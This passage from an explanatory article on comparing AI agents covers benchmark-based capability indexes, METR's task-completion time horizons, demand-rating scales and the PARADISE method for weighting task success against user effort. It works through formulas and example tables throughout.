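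They then tested whether developers' attention to well-known benchmarks inflates the estimates. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that leading developers report than on ones they don't, a gap equivalent to two or three months of progress. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps nearly as large, so the result is not good evidence of inflation, though it doesn't rule out a modest amount.

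Individual scores are less certain than the trend. Epoch AI publishes a 90% interval for each model:

| Model | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 149.6 | 148.6 to 150.8 |
| StableLM-Tuned-Alpha-7B | 54.3 | 32.6 to 71.8 |

The gap between the top two models is far too small to tell which is better. GPT-5.1's interval is narrow partly because the intervals measure distance from the two anchor models, and GPT-5.1 is very close to one of them. StableLM, a small model from 2023, is so weak that most benchmarks provide little information about it.

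Scores also change after publication. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, two points behind GPT-6 Astra. By 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, listed the score as 166. Epoch AI explains in its *FAQ* that a model's score can change even when its own results haven't, because each update fits all the data together. Anyone comparing two models should therefore take both scores from the same update.

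The Bayesian model cannot use a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch AI replaces it with 99.9%. The choice of replacement value affects the ECI, as Tim H (2026) notes in the title of a post, *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. On ARC-AGI, the formula matches an expected score of 99.9% to an ECI of 178, but 99% to 167. An AI model's ECI also depends on its other results, so the effect on its published score should be smaller than these 11 points.

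The size of the gaps between models depends on the shape of the curve, although Epoch AI says a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the data as well as the S-shaped curve did (R² of 0.868 and 0.864, where 1 is a perfect fit). The two shapes imply different spacing near the ends of each benchmark, so the order of models is more reliable than the distances between them.

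Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are somewhat too high. Most early results on a new benchmark are close to zero, where a large change in difficulty barely alters the expected score. The weighting of benchmarks is also partly arbitrary, since splitting one into two similar halves would roughly double its influence on every model's estimated capability.

The most important assumption is that a single number can describe an agent. In Ho and colleagues' data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which asks where a photograph was taken. Epoch AI now publishes separate indexes for some fields. In Lee's comparison, which agent is more capable depends on the work. GPT-6 Astra leads in mathematics with 170, but Claude Fable 5.1 leads in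 software engineering, 167 to 164.

### Using the time skilled people need

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures difficulty in human working time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes half the time. The length is how long the task takes a skilled person, regardless of how long the agent takes. The procedure has five steps:

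1. Collect tasks of very different lengths. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes the original collection as covering skills needed for research or software engineering, from a set of short tasks up to research projects.
2. Have skilled people do the tasks, and record how long each one typically takes. If nobody has been timed on a task, estimate its length.
3. Run the agent on the same tasks and record which it completes.
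4. Fit an S-shaped curve to the agent's success rate against the logarithm of the human time.
5. Read off the time at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−s(log₂H − log₂t)))

where t is the human time for a task, H is the agent's horizon and s is the slope, meaning how much the exponent changes each time the task length doubles. This is the item response curve with log₂t as the difficulty. The evaluator measures difficulty with a stopwatch instead of estimating it from other agents' results, so two agents can take different tasks without any link between them.

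For an agent with a horizon of 64 minutes and a slope of 0.6, a 16-minute task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so P = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.2)) = 77%. A 256-minute task is two doublings longer, so P = 1 / (1 + exp(1.2)) = 23%.

| Human time | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 92% |
| 16 minutes | 77% |
| 64 minutes | 50% |
| 256 minutes | 23% |
| 1,024 minutes (17 hours) | 8% |

An agent with a horizon of 64 minutes therefore can't reliably do an hour's work. It succeeds on only half of tasks that long, and few employers would accept that rate. The same curve gives the task length for any other success rate. This agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a person 13 minutes and 99% of the time on tasks that take a person 19 seconds.

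METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that the current suite has more tasks than the original but uses the same method. On both suites, the horizon of the leading models has doubled about every 196 days since 2019. On the original suite, it doubled every 165 days from 2023 onwards. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* notes that this was already half the figure its author had predicted for the end of the year.

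### Objections to the time horizon

The estimates for the best agents are based on limited evidence. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* notes that the suite has far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and that the human times for long tasks are more often guesses. METR acknowledges that even the larger suite has relatively few tasks that the newest models fail, and is working on harder ones.

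When a suite lacks tasks hard enough for an agent, the agent's estimated horizon depends on the assumed slope. Suppose an agent passes 90% of four-hour tasks and the suite has nothing longer. Its horizon is 51 hours with a slope of 0.6, but 18 hours with a slope of 1. The data near four hours might not distinguish between these slopes, and reading the curve more carefully can't make up for the missing longer tasks.

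The gap is likely to grow. When Epoch AI launched the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a five-point increase corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 19 points above Opus 4.6, so if that relationship still held, Fable 5.2's horizon would be around 170 hours, or a month of full-time work. Checking this would require timing people on projects that take weeks.

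A more basic objection is that slow tasks are not always hard. Copying out ten thousand numbers takes a person all day and a computer almost no time. Ho and colleagues computed capability scores without using human times, and these scores predicted the logarithm of METR's horizons with an R² of 0.85, compared with 0.62 for the typical single benchmark. This is good evidence that METR ranks agents much as other tests do, but it doesn't show that human time ranks tasks correctly. Repeating this comparison today would be less convincing, because METR's horizons are now one of the 59 inputs to the ECI.

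An agent's horizon also depends on which people are timed. If METR had hired workers who were twice as fast on every task, every agent's horizon would halve, but the ratios between agents and the doubling time would stay the same. Claims such as "A's horizon is four times B's" are therefore more reliable than claims such as "A can do 12-hour tasks". Leaving out people who give up can also distort the scale, because a task that half the workers give up on may then look as easy as one they all finish.

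Evidence from OpenAI suggests that a horizon measured on one kind of work doesn't carry over well to another. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. That puts the 50% point a little above two hours, well short of the 12 hours METR had estimated for an older model on METR's own tasks.

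Success also varied by kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users. If the two kinds of task were equally long, a slope of 0.6 would make the horizon for monitoring about 16 times as long as that for writing serving code. The average for a research department would then not describe either kind of work well.

The trend at OpenAI is closer to METR's. With the same slope, a rise from 23% to 46% in seven months amounts to a doubling about every four months. But OpenAI's staff choose which tasks to give agents, and they may choose harder ones as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

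### Rating what each task demands

Demand scales rate a task on several demands instead of giving it a single difficulty score. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou et al., 2025) presents 18 rubrics for demands such as reasoning and specialised knowledge. A language model uses the rubrics to rate how much of each ability is needed to answer a question correctly. The collection of rated questions, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), draws on existing benchmarks and covers 63 tasks.

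The agent then answers the questions. For each scale, the evaluator plots its success rate against the demand level, and the level at which success falls to one half serves as its ability on that scale. The result is a separate ability score for each kind of demand. An invented example with two scales shows what this adds:

| | Knowledge | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Agent P's ability | 4 | 2 |
| Agent Q's ability | 2 | 4 |
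| Demands of a history quiz | 3 | 1 |
| Demands of a logic puzzle | 1 | 3 |

P should do well on the quiz and badly on the puzzle, and Q the reverse. If a benchmark contained equal numbers of both kinds of task, the agents would get about the same total, and a single capability score would not show this difference.

The method assumes that a level 3 for reasoning means the same in a medical question as in a programming one. One way to test this is to check whether a relationship between demands and success found on some benchmarks also holds on others. Zhou and colleagues trained programs they call assessors to predict from the demand levels whether each of 15 language models would answer a given question correctly. The assessors beat predictors that used the text of the question, and their advantage was largest on tasks and benchmarks absent from the training data. Human working times and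 jointly estimated difficulties can't easily be used to make such predictions, because they aren't available for a new task until somebody has tried it.

An assessor can use anything correlated with success to predict it, so good predictions don't prove that the scales measure what their names suggest. Zhou and colleagues also tested assessors with and without three features that are not abilities: how unusual a question is, how long it takes and how hard its answer is to guess. The last feature separates the chance of a lucky guess from the demands of the task, which kappa alone can't do.

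*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses the ratings to anticipate mistakes. An assessor receives a question's demand profile and estimates the risk of an error before the model answers. The paper also uses these profiles to diagnose when other warning signs of unreliability succeed or fail.

Agentic tasks are harder to rate than exam questions. The rubrics describe the prompt, but the prompt in a flight-booking task may be one sentence. A rater who sees only that sentence will miss most of the difficulty, which lies in the airline's policy, the state of the database and what the customer says next. The rater may also lack the knowledge to recognise how hard a question is, particularly when the rater is a language model that can't answer it. An evaluator should show raters the policy and tools, and have people rate a sample independently.

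### Whether people and models find the same tasks hard

Using human time or human-written rubrics to measure difficulty assumes that what is hard for people is hard for models. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues (2026) looked for exceptions by starting with questions that some model had got wrong and keeping those that people found easy.

Four people tried each of 315 initial questions using only pen and paper or a plain notepad, and got 80.3% right. Kelly and colleagues then removed every question that fewer than three of the four had answered correctly, along with others, which left 136. People got 90.8% of these right and took a median of one minute. Selecting questions based on these same people's answers raised the success rate, so a new group would probably do slightly worse.

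The finished test has 544 questions. The five best of 18 models got between 96% and 98% right on a single try, so an individual person is not clearly better than the best models even on questions chosen to be easy for people. But these five models were less dependable across repeated tries and close variants of each question, averaging 86% when Kelly and colleagues required correct answers on all of them.

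The time-horizon curve predicts that an agent with a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 should fail about 0.3% of one-minute tasks, but the best models here failed 2% to 4% on a single try. The comparison is unfair to the curve because Kelly and colleagues started from questions that a model had already gotten wrong, and METR's tasks are about software. It still shows that a long horizon does not guarantee success on every short task.

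People took a median of one minute on both the image questions and the questions about space and position, so a scale based on human time would rate them as about equally difficult. It would not capture what makes some of them hard for models. Errors in visual perception made up 73% of the models' wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text.

People and models therefore seem to agree on difficulty well enough to order tasks within one field. In programming, for example, longer jobs are usually harder for both. Their agreement is a poor basis for comparing tasks across fields, because a minute of looking at a picture and a minute of reading are equal amounts of human work, but one can be much harder for a model than the other.

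### Building the guessing floor into the curve

All of these curves start at zero, so they make agents look more able than they are on tests where guessing can succeed. Suppose the agent with the 64-minute horizon can pass a quarter of the tasks it can't do by guessing. The curve needs a floor c, as in the three-parameter formula:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−s(log₂H − log₂t)))

| Human time | Without guessing | With a floor of 25% |
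|---|---|---|
| 16 minutes | 77% | 83% |
| 64 minutes | 50% | 63% |
| 256 minutes | 23% | 42% |
| 1,024 minutes | 8% | 31% |

An evaluator who looked for the 50% point in the last column would report a horizon of 143 minutes, more than twice the true figure. Reading the horizon at 62.5%, halfway between the floor and 100%, gives the correct 64 minutes.

The alternative is to remove the floor before fitting, as Epoch AI does. It rescales each multiple-choice benchmark so that random guessing scores 0, using the kappa formula with the guessing rate as P(E). It also adjusts the upper end of the scale when it knows some of a benchmark's answers are wrong. An earlier version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had errors in 43% of the problems in its first three tiers. The highest possible score was therefore 57%, so a raw score of 40% becomes 0.40 / 0.57 = 70%.

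Rescaling suits benchmark averages but not individual answers, because a wrong answer gets a negative score, which can't be a probability. For question-by-question data, the curve's minimum should be set to the chance level instead. Averages can also fall below chance through bad luck, which makes their rescaled scores negative. Epoch AI's model, which accepts only scores between 0 and 1, replaces any score below 0.1% with 0.1%.

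Neither method recovers the information lost to guessing. When an agent's ability equals the difficulty of the questions and the guessing floor is 25%, the evaluator needs about 67% more questions to estimate the ability as precisely as with no guessing. Before fitting a curve, evaluators should still remove tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing.

### Which comparisons each method supports

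| Method | What the evaluator needs | What the evaluator can then claim |
|---|---|---|
| Joint estimation | Tests linked by shared agents or questions | A is more able than B at what these tests have in common, even if they took different ones |
| Human time | Times from people of similar skill, in one field | A completes longer tasks of this kind than B does |
| Demand ratings | The same rubrics for every task, and each agent's past results | A is more likely than B to succeed on a new task with a given profile |

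Walker and colleagues wanted to compare agents that do different tasks, such as finding trains and talking a user through repairing a circuit. Joint estimation could not have done this in 1997, because neither agent could attempt the other's task and no third agent could attempt both. General-purpose language models can now attempt both, so testing ten of them on the two tasks would show which is harder for them. Using that result to compare the specialised agents would assume that the difference in difficulty is the same for them as for the language models. This is doubtful for an agent built around a 1990s speech recogniser.

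Timing a railway clerk and an electronics technician would avoid the need for a link, but it would treat a minute of one job as equivalent to a minute of the other. Demand ratings would show how the jobs differ, for example that the clerk's depends on distinguishing city names and the technician's on keeping track of a long sequence of tests, but they would not give an overall ranking of the two agents.

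When both agents can attempt the same tasks, running them on those tasks is cheaper and more convincing than any of these methods. Otherwise, joint estimation is the best choice for agents that do broadly similar work, if many other agents have taken both tests. Human time is easier to explain to people outside the field and is most useful for tracking progress on one kind of work. Of the three methods, only demand ratings can give a forecast without new trials when no agent has tried the task yet.

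## Fitting the weights of success and cost by regression

Kappa and the difficulty scales rank agents by task success alone and leave out how much trouble users have along the way. In the train example, agent A has the higher kappa, but its callers spend much more of each call correcting it. To say which agent is better overall, an evaluator has to decide how much extra trouble a given gain in success is worth. Walker and colleagues estimate this from users' satisfaction ratings. They use linear regression to find the weights that make a weighted sum of the success and trouble measurements the best predictor of those ratings.

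### The performance function

The combined score is

performance = α × N(kappa) − Σ wᵢ × N(cᵢ)

Each cᵢ is a cost, such as the number of utterances in the call, and wᵢ is its weight. α is the weight on success. N converts a value to a z-score, its distance from the sample mean in standard deviations:

N(x) = (x − mean of x) / standard deviation of x

In the example below, calls have 38.6 utterances on average, with a standard deviation of 18.9. A call with 23 utterances has a z-score of −0.83. The formula subtracts costs, so this shorter-than-average call gains points.

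Costs can measure efficiency, such as the number of turns or seconds, or quality, such as the number of repair utterances, which the caller and agent use to clear up a misunderstanding. If an utterance deals with two attributes and only one needs repair, it counts as half a repair.

Without z-scores, a weight depends on the unit of measurement. In *Scaling regression inputs by dividing by two standard deviations*, Gelman (2007) predicts the logarithm of men's earnings from their height. The coefficient is 0.024 per inch, 0.00096 per millimetre or 1,549 per mile, and all three describe the same relationship. Z-scores have no unit, so kappa, seconds and utterances can go into one sum. Walker and colleagues claim that the size of each weight then shows how much that factor contributes to satisfaction, but this holds only for the sample used in the regression.

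### From ratings to weights

Once the evaluator has a satisfaction rating, a kappa and the costs for every call, four steps remain:

1. Convert kappa and the costs to z-scores and regress satisfaction on all of them.
2. Drop the factors that don't predict satisfaction significantly or that duplicate another factor, and fit the regression again.
3. Score every call with the new weights and average the scores for each agent.
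4. Test whether the difference between the agents is larger than chance variation between calls would explain.

The satisfaction rating can come from one question or several, and the choice affects all four steps. The usual PARADISE survey has eight questions, about topics such as the clarity of the agent's voice and whether the user would use it again, and evaluators add up the answers. Hajdinjak and Mihelič cite Hone and Graham's objection that such a total is meaningless unless all the questions measure the same thing, and suggest adding up only the answers about the part of the system under study.

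The weights can also be fitted to targets other than satisfaction, such as sales. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce*, weighted quality ratings by their link to sales. The resulting score tracked sales better than an equally weighted one, but the comparison used the same 60 conversations that were used to choose the weights.

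According to Walker and colleagues, an evaluator who has the weights needs no more ratings, because the formula predicts satisfaction from kappa and the costs. It is safer to keep collecting some ratings. In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) predict users' satisfaction with coding agents and use new ratings to correct systematic errors in the predictions.

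### The 16-user example

Walker and colleagues illustrate the method with invented data for 16 users, eight for each agent. The last column, which is not in their table, shows the rating that the final regression predicts.

| User | Agent | Satisfaction | Kappa | Utterances | Repairs | Predicted satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 1 | 46 | 30 | 1.95 |
| 2 | A | 2 | 1 | 50 | 30 | 1.95 |
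| 3 | A | 2 | 1 | 52 | 30 | 1.95 |
| 4 | A | 3 | 1 | 40 | 20 | 3.12 |
| 5 | A | 4 | 1 | 23 | 10 | 4.28 |
| 6 | A | 2 | 1 | 50 | 36 | 1.25 |
| 7 | A | 1 | 0.46 | 75 | 30 | 0.81 |
| 8 | A | 1 | 0.19 | 60 | 30 | 0.24 |
| 9 | B | 6 | 1 | 8 | 0 | 5.44 |
| 10 | B | 5 | 1 | 15 | 1 | 5.33 |
| 11 | B | 6 | 1 | 10 | 0.5 | 5.39 |
| 12 | B | 5 | 1 | 20 | 3 | 5.09 |
| 13 | B | 1 | 0.19 | 45 | 18 | 1.63 |
| 14 | B | 1 | 0.46 | 50 | 22 | 1.74 |
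| 15 | B | 2 | 0.19 | 34 | 18 | 1.63 |
| 16 | B | 2 | 0.46 | 40 | 18 | 2.20 |

A got every value right in six of its eight calls, compared with four for B, so A has the higher mean kappa (0.83 to 0.66). But A's calls needed 27 repairs on average, compared with 10 for B's, and B's callers were happier, with a mean rating of 3.5 compared with 2.0 for A's.

With all three factors in the regression, only kappa and repairs are significant predictors (p < .02). Walker and colleagues drop the number of utterances, fit again and get

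performance = 0.40 × N(kappa) − 0.78 × N(repairs)

These two factors account for 92% of the variance in satisfaction. Nobody should expect this from real callers, whose ratings fit much less neatly.

Agent A's mean kappa is 0.24 standard deviations above the overall mean, and its mean number of repairs is 0.69 standard deviations above. Its performance is therefore 0.40 × 0.24 − 0.78 × 0.69 = −0.44. Agent B's is 0.44. B scores higher despite its lower kappa, but a t-test of the difference gives a p-value just under .07, which Walker and colleagues treat only as a trend. The test also does not account for error in the weights, which were estimated from the same 16 calls.

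Regression on this table gives weights of 0.40 and 0.78 only if satisfaction is also converted to a z-score. If the ratings stay on their original scale, the weights are 0.74 and 1.43. Hajdinjak and Mihelič point out that the early PARADISE papers never mention standardising satisfaction. They advise standardising it along with the other variables, then converting the predictions back to the original scale, which they say makes the predictions more accurate.

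Predictions should be converted from z-scores back to ratings because readers can understand a predicted rating of 4.28, but the conversion doesn't make the predictions more accurate. User 5 gave a rating of 4 and the fit predicts 4.28, an error of 7%. In z-scores, the rating is 0.68 and the prediction 0.83, an error of 22%. Both percentages describe the same error, but the second is larger because the error is divided by a smaller number.

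After this conversion, the agents' performance scores differ by 1.6 rating points, close to the actual difference of 1.5. The ratings already showed that callers preferred B. The regression adds a likely reason for that preference (the repairs) and a way to score a later version of the agent without another survey.

### The exchange rate between success and cost

The weights of 0.40 for kappa and 0.78 for repairs compare one standard deviation of kappa with one standard deviation of repairs, so they don't mean that repairs matter about twice as much as success. Most readers won't know how large either standard deviation is. Walker and colleagues don't convert the weights back into the original units, but their table gives the standard deviations needed to do so, which are 0.348 for kappa and 12.30 for repairs.

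- Going from chance level to perfect success raises performance by 0.40 / 0.348 = 1.15.
- Each repair utterance lowers performance by 0.78 / 12.30 = 0.063.
- Perfect success is therefore worth 1.15 / 0.063, or about 18 repair utterances.

Running the regression on the original measurements gives the same exchange rate, in an equation that needs no z-scores:

predicted satisfaction = 3.33 + 2.12 × kappa − 0.116 × repairs

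B wins because A's lead of 0.17 in kappa is worth about three repairs, but A needs 17 more repairs per call. A would come out ahead only if perfect success were worth more than 100 repairs. Sixteen calls don't determine this exchange rate precisely, but its 95% interval runs from about 9 to 30 repairs, well below 100. The doubt about B's lead comes almost entirely from variation between calls rather than from the weights.

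Munda and Nardo (2005), in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*, prove that the weights in a weighted sum can only be exchange rates of this kind. They wrote about indexes that rank countries, whose builders usually give the largest weight to whatever they consider most important. Suppose the builders decide that 100 million euros of GDP makes up for a loss of one percentage point in protected species. If they switch to GDP per person, the same trade-off might become 100 euros per person, so the weight on GDP has to change even though they value wildlife as much as before. Putting the variables on a common scale first doesn't help, because the right weights then depend on the scaling method.

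Evaluators who combine success and cost should publish the exchange rate they used, because readers may disagree with it. A traveller with a job interview in Milano would put up with far more than 18 repairs to get the right train, while a company that pays for each minute on the phone might accept fewer. If the evaluator also reports kappa and repairs separately, rather than only a combined performance of −0.44, both can apply their own rate and see whether the ranking changes.

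Economists routinely publish such rates. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026), 1,999 users of AI assistants chose repeatedly between hypothetical subscription plans that differed in price and data handling. Dividing each feature's coefficient by the price coefficient gave the feature's value in dollars. Keeping human reviewers out of one's conversations was worth $11.20 a month, which readers can compare with their own preferences.

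An evaluator can also ask people directly for the exchange rate between success and cost. Munda and Nardo recommend adjusting one of two options until people are indifferent between them. For the train agents, an evaluator would ask callers how many corrections they would accept to be certain of getting the right train. Munda and Nardo admit that this is much harder than choosing weights by importance. It also relies on people predicting their own reactions, whereas PARADISE asks them to rate a call they have just made.

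### Simple sums and straight lines

The performance function adds up separate effects, so a repair lowers the score by the same amount whether or not the caller gets the right train. Walker and colleagues thought this was plausible for kappa and their cost measures, but allowed that later data might show otherwise. An evaluator could then transform the data or add interaction terms, which let the effect of one factor depend on another.

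The paper's table shows a possible interaction between task success and repairs. Each extra repair goes with a drop of 0.12 rating points among the ten calls with every value right, but only 0.05 among the other six. Six invented calls can't prove this, but one would expect it, because callers who didn't get the right information give a rating of 1 or 2 anyway, so further repairs can't lower it much.

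The function is also linear, so its predictions can fall outside the rating scale. User 8's predicted rating is 0.24, although the lowest rating anyone gave was 1.

These assumptions distort the performance score most when an agent fails at the task but needs few repairs. Suppose an agent hangs up as soon as the caller speaks. It gets no values right, so its kappa is −0.09, but it needs no repairs. Its performance score is about 0.2, well above agent A's −0.44.

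This happens partly because a weighted sum lets a low cost make up for any amount of failure. Munda and Nardo give the example of an environmental index in which clean air can compensate for a loss of drinking water. It also happens because every failed call in the table had at least 18 repairs, so the regression has no ratings for quick failures and extends the line to cover them. Evaluators should therefore run a do-nothing agent through the performance function as well as the benchmark's scorer. One solution is to set a minimum success rate and compare costs only among agents that reach it.

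### Costs that overlap

Long calls tend to have many repairs. In the 16-user table, utterances and repairs have a correlation of 0.91, so the regression can hardly separate their effects. The weight on repairs is 0.64 with a standard error of 0.22 when both costs are included, and 0.78 with a standard error of 0.08 when utterances are left out.

Hajdinjak and Mihelič advise against using two predictors together if their correlation is above 0.7 or below -0.7, because small changes in the data can then shift the weights a lot. The evaluator should remove the one less strongly related to satisfaction before fitting. Such pairs aren't always obvious. In both of their experiments with a weather service, the number of help messages correlated at 0.7 with the number of times the system failed to respond.

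Applied to the 16 users, this advice leads to a different result from Walker and colleagues' procedure. Taken alone, the number of utterances predicts satisfaction slightly better than the number of repairs does (correlations of −0.91 and −0.88). An evaluator who compared the two costs before fitting would therefore keep utterances and drop repairs:

| Cost kept | Weight on kappa | Weight on the cost | Variance explained | Perfect success is worth | Agent A | Agent B |
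|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs | 0.40 | 0.78 | 92% | 18 repairs | −0.44 | 0.44 |
| Utterances | 0.23 | 0.81 | 87% | 15 utterances | −0.41 | 0.41 |

B scores higher under both fits, but the weight on success falls by almost half in the second. The first fit suggests reducing misunderstandings, while the second suggests shortening calls, which a developer could do by removing the questions that catch misunderstandings. The regression can't determine which advice is right, because it shows only which measurements go together. Finding out would take an experiment that changes one cost and holds the other steady.

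Hajdinjak and Mihelič recommend backward elimination for choosing among the remaining predictors. The evaluator starts with all of them and repeatedly removes the one whose removal increases the squared prediction error least. The evaluator stops when the next removal would increase the error by more than a set multiple, usually two to four, of the average squared error left over. This limits the number of predictors, but irrelevant ones can still look useful by chance. If an evaluator tries 20 costs unrelated to satisfaction, on average one will pass a significance test at the 5% level.

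Hajdinjak and Mihelič also removed outliers before fitting, which raised the explained variance in their first experiment from 44% to 58%. Outliers may be the calls that annoyed callers most, so an evaluator who removes any should report the fit with and without them.

### How the sample changes the scores

A z-score describes a call relative to the other calls in the sample, so adding a third agent changes the means and standard deviations, and therefore every agent's score. Suppose agent C makes eight calls, gets every value right and needs 40 repairs in each call. With A's and B's calls unchanged and the weights left at 0.40 and 0.78, A's performance rises from −0.44 to −0.07 and B's from 0.44 to 0.63.

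The order can change too. The next example uses one kappa and one average number of repairs for each agent, with the same weights:

| Agent | Kappa | Repairs | Performance, P and Q only | Performance, with R added | Satisfaction from the plain equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.90 | 11 | −0.27 | 0.82 | 4.0 |
| Q | 0.50 | 10 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 3.2 |
| R | 0.70 | 30 | – | −0.90 | 1.3 |

With only two agents, Q scores higher than P because it needs one repair fewer, despite a far lower kappa. Any two different values have z-scores of 0.71 and −0.71, so a difference of one repair counts as much as a difference of any other size. Adding R increases the spread of repair counts, so the one-repair difference shrinks to almost nothing and P moves ahead. Perfect success is worth 1.3 repairs when only P and Q are compared and 29 when R is included.

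Scores based on many separate calls are less fragile, because each agent's calls vary. But Walker and colleagues run into the two-value problem when they score only the part of the call that repairs the departure city. The agents' kappas for that attribute, 0.70 and 0.33, become 0.71 and −0.71 when normalized. They assume a standard deviation of 2.79 for the repairs and keep the weights from whole calls. B's repair strategy scores 0.45 and A's −0.28, so they predict that an agent should use B's.

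With these standard deviations, the same two weights make perfect success worth 5.5 repairs instead of 18. A lower figure may be reasonable when only one of the four values is at stake, but the 5.5 comes from the spread of the numbers, not from any caller's rating.

Weights fitted separately to each sample aren't comparable either. A standardised weight is the plain coefficient multiplied by the standard deviation of the predictor and divided by that of the outcome, so it depends on how much the sample varies as well as on the strength of the effect. If repairs had varied half as much between the 16 calls, the weights for repairs and success would have been about equal, even with callers disliking each repair just as strongly.

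The University of Virginia Library's *The Shortcomings of Standardized Regression Coefficients* shows by simulation that comparing standardised coefficients across populations can mislead. In the simulation, a predictor has twice as strong an effect in one population as in another, but its standard deviation is 4 in the first and 9 in the second. The standardised coefficient is larger where the effect is weaker, and collecting more data doesn't correct this.

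Gelman still favours routinely standardising to make a regression easier to read, but alongside the coefficients on the original scale. This is sensible for performance functions too. If an evaluator publishes the equation in the original units, anyone can score a new agent without changing the old scores. Evaluators who prefer z-scores can also keep the old scores fixed by publishing the means and standard deviations of the first sample and using them for every later agent.

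## How well the fitted weights have held up

Walker and colleagues fitted their performance function to 16 invented calls. Researchers have since fitted the same kind of function to real conversations with an email reader, a weather service, a chatbot and a coding assistant. These later functions often predict satisfaction moderately well for the agent and users whose data they were fitted to, but less reliably for other agents or users. Most of them leave out kappa.

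### The email agent

ELVIS was an agent that read people their email over the phone. For Walker (2000), in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection*, 73 people each made three calls to it, 219 in all, to find things such as the time and place of a meeting. ELVIS varied its behaviour at random. In some calls it told the caller what to say at each step, and in others it waited for a request. After each call, the caller wrote down the information they had found, said whether they had completed the task and filled in a satisfaction survey. The regression gave

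performance = 0.27 × N(completion) + 0.54 × N(recognition) − 0.09 × N(interruptions) + 0.15 × N(rejections)

Completion is the caller's yes-or-no answer to whether the task was completed, and recognition measures how much of the caller's speech ELVIS understood. The last two terms are how often callers talked over the agent and how often the agent said it had not understood. Together the four terms explain 39% of the variance in satisfaction, compared with 92% in the invented example.

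Walker's function omits kappa, although she could have calculated it from what callers wrote down. She explains in a footnote that in earlier work the user's belief about success had predicted satisfaction better than kappa did. This is a sensible choice for predicting ratings, but it changes what the function rewards. A call now counts as a success even if the caller writes down the wrong meeting room, as long as the caller believes the task was completed. The function also no longer corrects for chance, which was the original reason for comparing agents by kappa.

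The positive weight on rejections is odd because every "I didn't understand you" raises the predicted score. The weight may be positive because callers prefer a rejection to an agent that acts on something they never said. But Walker also used rejections to calculate the recognition score, so the two terms overlap and neither weight can be interpreted alone.

To test the function, Walker repeatedly fitted it to nine-tenths of the calls and used it to predict the rest. It explained 37% of the variance in the calls used for fitting and 38% in the held-out calls, so it was not just fitting noise. However, she divided the data by call, and each person had made three calls, so most of the held-out calls came from people whose other calls had helped set the weights. Walker concluded only that the function should work for new ELVIS dialogues, which is about as much as this test can support.

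### Other agents and other users

*Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) summarises a harder test from 2000 that used 544 dialogues with the agents ELVIS, TOOT (for train timetables) and ANNIE (for voice dialling and messages).

| Calls used to fit the function | Calls used to test it | Variance explained in the test |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of all calls | The other 10% | 50% |
| ELVIS | TOOT | 55% |
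| ELVIS | ANNIE | 36% |
| Novice users | Expert users of ANNIE | 4% |

The function fitted to ELVIS explained 42% of the variance on ELVIS and more than that on TOOT. This can happen if TOOT's calls varied more in quality, since large differences are easier to predict. All three agents worked by telephone and depended on imperfect speech recognition, so a function that mainly measures mishearing should work reasonably well for each. The result doesn't show that the function would work for an agent that writes code.

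Walker, Kamm and Boland (2000) reported that their models generalised well across two systems, and called them a "first approximation" to a general model of usability. But the last row of the table shows that a function fitted to novices explained almost none of the variation in experts' ratings, even though ANNIE was among the agents in the study. Experts may care about different things, or their ratings may have been so similar that there was little to predict. Either way, an evaluator who fits weights to first-time users has no grounds for applying them to people who use the agent every day.

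Differences between individuals cause the same problem on a smaller scale. According to the survey, Engelbrecht and colleagues found in 2008 that individual users' ratings were also difficult to predict with PARADISE. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) evaluates whether a particular reply satisfies a particular person, rather than using one function for all users. It uses feedback from the people who had the original conversations.

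Ratings by trained observers are easier to predict than users' own ratings. The survey describes work by Schmitt and Ultes, who had experts rate each exchange in calls to a bus-timetable agent. A model using automatically logged features had a correlation of 0.86 with the experts' ratings of laboratory calls, but only 0.67 with the callers' own ratings. The expert-rating model trained on laboratory calls also carried over fairly well to calls from the public, with a correlation of 0.70, compared with 0.78 for a model trained on public calls. The experts were judging how well the conversation went, so their ratings don't replace checking whether the caller got the right bus information.

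### Two versions of a weather service

Two experiments by Hajdinjak and Mihelič show whether weights fitted to one version of an agent suit the next. In both, a hidden human interpreted what callers said, which removed most speech-recognition errors. The human also decided how the service should respond in the first experiment, but a newly written dialogue manager did so in the second.

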